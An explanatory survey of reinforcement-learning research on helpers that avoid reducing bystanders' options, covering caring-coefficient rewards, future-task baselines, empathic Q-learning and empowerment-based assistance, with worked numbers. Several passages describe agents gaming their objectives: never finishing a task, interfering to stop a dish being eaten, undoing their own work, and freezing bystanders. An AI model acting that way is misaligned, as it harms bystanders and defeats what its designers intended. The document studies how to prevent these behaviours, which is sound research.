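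Comparing how often the recipient succeeds with the trained helper and with no helper, from the same starting positions and with the same goals, shows whether the helper is useful. On the dead-end grid, the recipient always reaches the apple when left alone, so the helper can only leave its success rate unchanged or lower it. On the door grid, the recipient cannot succeed without help. Averaging the results would let successes on the door grid hide failures on the dead-end grid. A third run, with a helper that is present but does nothing, is also useful because the helper's body can obstruct a narrow passage whatever it has learned.

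A final test would repeat the comparison with a recipient that keeps learning alongside the helper. All the results above come from recipients whose policies were frozen before the helper's training began. A person who notices that a door opens whenever they approach will start relying on it, and one who keeps finding a machine in the corridor may give up on the apple. A person who no longer wants anything in particular has high immediate choice, so the helper's score could rise as the helper stops being useful.

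## Avoiding harm to other agents' future options

Here the helper has its own task, and the aim is to finish it without removing options that other agents would have afterwards. These agents are bystanders, whom the helper affects but doesn't work for. For example, a robot cooking its own meal in a shared kitchen can spoil the next person's dinner by leaving the fridge open.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues give the helper its ordinary reward $r_1$ at every step, plus a payment at the end that depends on the state in which it leaves the world:

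$$r(s,a,s') = \begin{cases} \alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') & \text{if the task continues} \\ \alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2\, F(s') & \text{if the task ends in } s' \end{cases}$$

$F(s')$ scores how well the bystanders could do from state $s'$. The weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, called caring coefficients, set how much the helper's own reward and the bystanders' prospects count, respectively. The helper starts with a list of possible value functions $V$, each with probability $P(V)$. These functions can belong to different bystanders or be competing guesses about one bystander. The simplest score is their probability-weighted average, $F(s') = \sum_V P(V)\,V(s')$. Without discounting, Krakovna and colleagues' future-task reward is the special case in which every value function is the helper's own.

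In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, a workshop version of the same work, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues show why it matters whose value functions the helper uses. They ran four kitchen scenarios with both weights set to 1. The table gives the extra steps the helper took and the extra steps the next cook then needed.

| Scenario | Own task only: helper, next cook | Helper's own future abilities: helper, next cook | Next cook's value: helper, next cook |
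|---|---|---|---|
| Salad: food spoils if the fridge stays open | 0, fails | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Peanut: the next cook has an allergy | 0, fails | 1, fails | 2, 0 |
| Salt: the next cook is shorter | 0, fails | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cookies: the next cook needs a hot oven | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

In the peanut scenario, a helper that considers only its own future cooking wipes the kitchen down in one step, while a helper that considers the next cook takes two steps to disinfect it. In the salt scenario, a tall helper that plans for itself may put the salt on the top shelf. The helper in the experiment knew the next cook's value function for certain, so the experiment does not show that a helper could find out about an allergy.

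In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues apply the same idea to symbolic planning, where a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. They define negative side effects by how they affect other agents' agency, and compute plans that minimise these side effects.

### Average, worst case or no losses

The average allows a large gain for one bystander to make up for a loss to another. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also propose a worst-case score, which uses only the lowest of the possible values, and a score that gives no credit for improvements:

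$$F_{\text{worst}}(s') = \min_{V:\,P(V)>0} V(s'), \qquad F_{\text{neg}}(s') = \sum_V P(V)\,\min\bigl(V(s'),\, V(s_0)\bigr),$$

where $s_0$ is the state in which the helper started.

One comparison of the scores uses a room with one doll and six agents, one of which is the helper. Each agent enters by its own door, plays with the doll, leaves it somewhere and goes out the way it came. Every step carries a penalty of 1. When the score averages over the other agents, the helper puts the doll close to most of them. When the score uses the worst case, the helper puts the doll where the furthest agent's walk is as short as possible. When the score gives no credit for improvements, the helper leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would make one agent's walk longer. A helper that considers only its own future abilities leaves the doll by its own door, and one that considers only its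 current task carries the doll away.

In a made-up version on a line of cells, five bystanders enter at cells 1, 2, 3, 4 and 11, and the doll starts at cell 9. A bystander's value is minus its distance from the doll. Lower numbers are better, and the best place under each score is in bold.

| Where the helper leaves the doll | Average distance | Greatest distance | Average distance, no credit for improvements |
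|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 3 | **2.4** | 8 | 6.8 |
| Cell 6 | 3.8 | **5** | 6.2 |
| Cell 9 (start) | 5.6 | 8 | **5.6** |

Moving the doll to cell 3 saves three bystanders six steps each and a fourth bystander four steps, but it adds six steps for the fifth. The last column counts only the added steps. No term in $F_{\text{neg}}$ can exceed its value at the start, so leaving everything unchanged always gets the highest possible score. The helper can still do some harm if it compensates for it, because the comparison covers everything a value function includes. For example, it could break a bystander's mug and leave a cake to make up for it.

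A fourth version separates the bystanders from the guesses about each one, and pays the helper according to the worst-off agent:

$$F_{\text{worst-off}}(s') = \min_i\; \alpha_i \sum_j P(V_{ij})\, V^{(i)}_j(s').$$

Here agent $i$ has its own weight $\alpha_i$ in place of the shared $\alpha_2$, and $V^{(i)}_j$ is the $j$th guess about the agent's value function. Suppose one bystander has a 1% chance of a value of −100 and otherwise a value of 0, while another has −5 for certain. The worst-case score uses the −100, however unlikely it is. The worst-off score uses the second bystander's −5, because the first one's expected value is only −1.

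Giving a bystander a larger weight in this formula can have the opposite of the intended effect. If values are negative, as they are when every step has a negative reward, a larger weight makes the bystander appear worse off, so the helper gives it priority. But if values are positive, it makes the bystander appear better off, and the helper may stop attending to it.

### How much weight the bystanders need

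Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues varied the weight a helper gave to a second agent in Craft World, a grid where agents collect wood and a hammer, fetch the only key, and make a box in a locked factory. When the second agent entered after the helper had left, a helper that gave it no weight took the key away. A small positive weight was enough to make the helper return the key. At high weights the helper also carried extra materials to the factory, with a penalty of 12 for the wood, and the two agents' average reward fell.

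They also let both agents act at the same time. The end-of-task payment no longer fits this case, so they gave the helper its own reward plus $\alpha_2$ times the second agent's reward at every step. The second agent followed a fixed policy. With $\alpha_1 = 1$, the helper learned one of three behaviours, depending on $\alpha_2$:

| Helper's behaviour | Helper's reward | Second agent's reward | Total | Weights at which it is best |
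|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the key | −24 | −123 | −147 | Below 1/90 |
| Uses the key first, then returns it | −25 | −33 | −58 | Between 1/90 and 1 |
| Waits and lets the other agent go first | −33 | −25 | −58 | Above 1 |

The switching weights follow from the rewards. Returning the key is better than keeping it when

$$-25 - 33\alpha_2 > -24 - 123\alpha_2, \quad\text{so}\quad 90\,\alpha_2 > 1.$$

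Waiting is better than going first when

$$-33 - 25\alpha_2 > -25 - 33\alpha_2, \quad\text{so}\quad 8\,\alpha_2 > 8.$$

Returning the key takes the helper one step and saves the second agent 90, so even a helper that barely cares about others will return it. Waiting takes the helper eight steps and saves the second agent eight. The total stays at −58, so a helper will wait only if it values the second agent's time more than its own.

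The threshold is only 1/90 because the second agent receives a penalty of 100 for failing to make its box. A penalty of 20 would have reduced the benefit of returning the key to 10 and raised the threshold to 1/10. With a penalty of 10 or less, no positive weight would have made the helper return the key, even though the second agent still couldn't make its box.

Giving one bystander a large weight can also lead the helper to restrict another. In a third environment, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues place a garden on the shortest path to an exit. The gardener loses 20 whenever someone walks through, and another bystander also wants to reach the exit. With a weight of 0 on the gardener, the helper walks through the garden. With a weight of 1, it goes around. With a weight of 10, it also builds a fence, losing 50 and forcing the other bystander to take the longer path. At that weight, the helper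 counts one crossing by the other bystander as a loss of 200. The fence becomes worthwhile at a weight slightly above 2.5.

A simpler version of the reward depends only on whether bystanders could start their tasks, not on how well they could do them. If all the tasks are equally likely, this reward is proportional to the number of tasks that bystanders could start, which makes it another count of options. In one example, five bystanders need the key to a mail room but cannot all enter every place where the helper may leave it. At a weight of 1, the helper left the key in the nearest room, which two of them could enter. At 5, it chose a room open to four, and at 25, it took the key to the common area, which all five could use.

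### What a considerate helper has to know

Computing any of these rewards requires the bystanders' value functions or reward functions, or at least a list of what they might try to do. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest that a designer could obtain this information by observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but they didn't try any of these methods. A helper with the wrong list may harm bystanders while its score indicates no harm.

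In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019), the helper learns from its own experience how good each state is for itself. To estimate how good a state is for the other agent, it imagines that the two have swapped places and uses its own value for the imagined state. It then acts on a weighted average of its own value and this estimate.

One test put a robot and a cat in the same grid. When they collided, the one that had been above or to the right harmed the other. The robot received a reward of 1 for every step until the cat harmed it, up to 500 steps. Robots that gave more weight to the cat harmed it less often, but they learned more slowly and survived less well, because harming the cat removed the only danger in the grid. In a second test, each additional battery was worth less than the one before. A robot that gave itself and a person equal weight shared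 the batteries most evenly.

The method removes the need for a list of value functions but assumes that the other agent wants what the robot wants. Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot may get a reward for plugging itself into a wall, whereas a cat would not. The method would also fail in the peanut scenario, because a robot with no peanut allergy would imagine itself as the next cook and find the kitchen clean enough. Bussmann and colleagues hand-coded the procedure for swapping places, and it used the cat's position even when the robot could not see the cat.

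A separate difficulty is that real bystanders' rewards are not in common units. This matters because the penalty in Craft World changed the threshold by changing the size of the second agent's loss. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a voting method could combine the value functions within a group. Voting by rankings would avoid the need for common units, but it would also ignore how much each person stands to lose.

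The bystanders follow fixed policies in all of these experiments. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues chose this in the 2022 conference version, reasoning that a robot cannot make people cooperate. But fixed policies also prevent the bystanders from adapting to the robot. A cook who expects the robot to disinfect the kitchen may stop checking, and the robot's learned value functions would then be out of date.

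The end-of-task reward can also give the helper a reason never to finish. Suppose each step has a reward of −1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the bystanders' value after the helper finishes is −50. Finishing on the next step scores $-1 + 0.9 \times (-50) = -46$, while continuing forever scores −10. The bystanders cannot start until the helper finishes, so if it continues forever they never get into the kitchen, but the formula counts no loss to them. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that an optimal helper always finishes if there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward and finishing is possible from every state, because never finishing would then give a total reward of minus infinity.

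### Choosing a baseline

To give no credit for improvements, we need a baseline state from which to measure gains and losses. The initial state is a reasonable baseline if nothing else changes while the helper works. Otherwise, the helper may treat every change as a loss and try to prevent even the changes that other agents want.

Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The helper's task doesn't involve the sushi, but a helper with the plain future-task reward takes a longer route to move the dish off the belt, because once the sushi is eaten, no future task involving it can be done.

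They call this an interference incentive and define it by removing the reward for the current task. If any policy then collects more of the auxiliary reward than a default policy such as doing nothing, the helper has a reason to interfere. In their smallest example, the world starts in state $x_0$ and moves irreversibly to $x_1$ unless the helper prevents it. We can read $x_0$ as food on a plate and $x_1$ as an empty plate. Interfering pays whenever

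$$F(x_0) > (1-\gamma)\,F(x_1),$$

where $F$ now gives the probability that a future task will require each state. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the helper keeps the food from being eaten unless an empty plate is at least 100 times as likely to be the future task. Keeping the food is attractive because it leaves both states available, while an empty plate leaves only one.

Their remedy is to compare the helper with an imaginary twin that has followed the default policy since the beginning. A future task counts only once both could have completed it:

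$$V_i(s, s^{\text{twin}}) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\, N_i(s^{\text{twin}}))}\bigr],$$

where $N_i$ is the number of steps needed to complete task $i$. In a deterministic environment this equals the smaller of the two values. The helper can therefore never score higher than it would by following the default policy, and it has no reason to interfere. In the restaurant, the helper with exact values interfered once per episode without the baseline and never with it. With a neural network estimating the values, the average fell from 0.64 to 0.05. Adding the baseline did not change the number of side effects in the other test environments.

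The same idea would stop the helper from blocking the corridor in the earlier worked example. At a horizon of 3 and $\gamma = 0.7$, blocking scored 46.7 and leaving the way clear scored 33.5. If we cap the recipient's count at each step to what it would have been with the helper out of the way, blocking scores only 31.5. However, the cap also removes the reward for opening a door that would otherwise stay shut, so it suits a helper that should do no harm but not one meant to increase someone's options.

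Capping a total is also weaker than comparing goals one at a time. Krakovna and colleagues considered penalising any fall in empowerment and found that this would miss some damage. Empowerment can stay the same if the helper makes one state unreachable and another reachable, so the helper could destroy a vase without penalty by making some other state reachable.

Doing nothing is hard to define. Krakovna and colleagues compare the helper's behavior with a default policy run from the start of the episode, whereas related methods compare each action with doing nothing for that one step. Suppose the helper opens the front door on its way to a shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so under the one-step comparison the helper has no reason to go back and close the door. If the helper had followed the default policy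 from the start, the door would have stayed closed and the vase intact, so under that comparison it has a reason to go back.

The comparison from the start can lead the helper to undo its own work. If its task is to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, it may collect its reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have fallen off the belt if the helper had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues suggest rewarding the helper in every state where the vase is intact, instead of only for removing it from the belt.

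Chance makes the comparison harder still. If a visitor knocks over a vase on 10% of visits, the helper should neither stop the visitor on those visits nor break the vase itself on the others. To do this, it would need to know whether the visitor was going to break the vase on this visit. A simulator can replay the same random events with and without the helper, but Krakovna and colleagues do not know how to do this outside a simulator.

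### When helping one person costs another

A helper that serves a recipient can harm bystanders in the same way, by treating them as part of the scenery. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* measures this harm as a loss of effective empowerment. For a helper's policy $\pi$, the bystander's total is

$$J_B(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathcal{E}_B(S_t; \pi)\right],$$

where $\mathcal{E}_B$ is the bystander's effective empowerment over the next few steps. The helper disempowers the bystander if $J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi)$ is positive, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference policy. The paper proves that this happens when the losses from actions that help the recipient at the bystander's expense outweigh the bystander's other gains. That is close to restating the definition, and it does not predict which environments will cause trouble.

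The researchers generated 400 five-by-five grids with walls, movable boxes, a recipient, a bystander and a helper. The recipient and the bystander each walked to a goal, which then reappeared elsewhere. The researchers trained the helper either to maximise the recipient's effective empowerment over three steps or to help the recipient reach an inferred goal. Neither objective included the bystander. The table gives the share of grids in which the helper disempowered the bystander, with 100 grids in each row.

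| What the helper can do | Maximising the recipient's empowerment | Inferring the recipient's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differed significantly only in the last two rows. A more capable helper was not always more harmful. The researchers suggest that a helper able to move any box has more ways to free the recipient, so it is less likely to get in the bystander's way.

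The two objectives differ most on freezing. The researchers' explanation is that a goal-inferring helper treats the bystander's movements as interference with the recipient's route, which freezing removes. The empowerment score simulates futures in which the bystander moves at random, so a helper using it already allows for those movements and gains little by freezing the bystander. If this is right, the low rate of 27% comes more from how the researchers estimated empowerment than from empowerment itself. A bystander who gets in the way makes it less certain where the recipient will end up, so an exact calculation under the helper's real policy could reward freezing.

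The estimate also leaves out how the helper would respond to an agent's actions. The published algorithm fixes an agent's first action, then moves everyone at random, including the helper, and measures how much the first action reveals about that agent's position three steps later. The helper's learned policy therefore affects the score only through the situations it creates. If that policy would always undo the bystander's next action, the score would not fall, although the definition would count this as a loss of influence.

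The rates also depend on the reference policy, which the researchers call "no assistance" although it is a helper that acts at random. In one grid, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the trained helper left it there because the recipient's goal never appeared in that corner. This counts as disempowerment because a helper moving boxes at random would sometimes have freed the bystander. Compared with a helper that did nothing, the trained helper would not have reduced the bystander's options. In the last row of the table, a random helper would also sometimes freeze the bystander, which makes the reference easier to match.

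The definition also counts any loss, however small. If the researchers applied it literally to noisy estimates, a helper with no real effect on the bystander would appear to disempower it in about half the grids. Most of the rates between 43% and 61% would then be hard to tell from chance, though the 96% rate is far outside that range. The generator also built grids in which boxes could trap the recipient at the start, so the rates are weak evidence of how often such conflicts arise elsewhere.

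As a simple remedy, the researchers tried maximising the sum of the recipient's and the bystander's empowerment, weighted equally. They tested this on 110 new layouts where agents had to collect a key before reaching a goal. The ordinary empowerment-maximising helper disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In those 106, the new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of cases and made no significant difference in the rest. It also raised the bystander's reward and significantly lowered the recipient's. The helper also needs to know what actions each bystander can take, which becomes harder as more people share the space.

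Equal weights are a choice about whose interests matter, as the researchers acknowledge. Someone who buys a robot assistant might accept the equivalent of returning the key in Craft World, which takes one step and saves someone else 90 steps. They would be less willing to wait eight steps so that a stranger could save eight.

### Would a count of states notice the harm?

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* favours empowerment over measures of reachability because an agent can lose all influence over where it ends up and still reach everywhere it could before, as in the earlier example with four places.

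The argument is correct, but the experiments do not test it. The researchers describe four ways their helpers harmed bystanders: standing on a bystander's goal, narrowing a passage with boxes, leaving it trapped in a corner, and freezing it. Each limits where the bystander can go within a few steps, so a count of reachable states would probably have detected these harms too.

The researchers also did not train a helper to maximise the number of states the recipient can reach. Such a helper might do less harm than the goal-inferring one, because it would have no single route to keep clear. But it might just as easily push boxes into the bystander's path whenever that let the recipient reach another cell.
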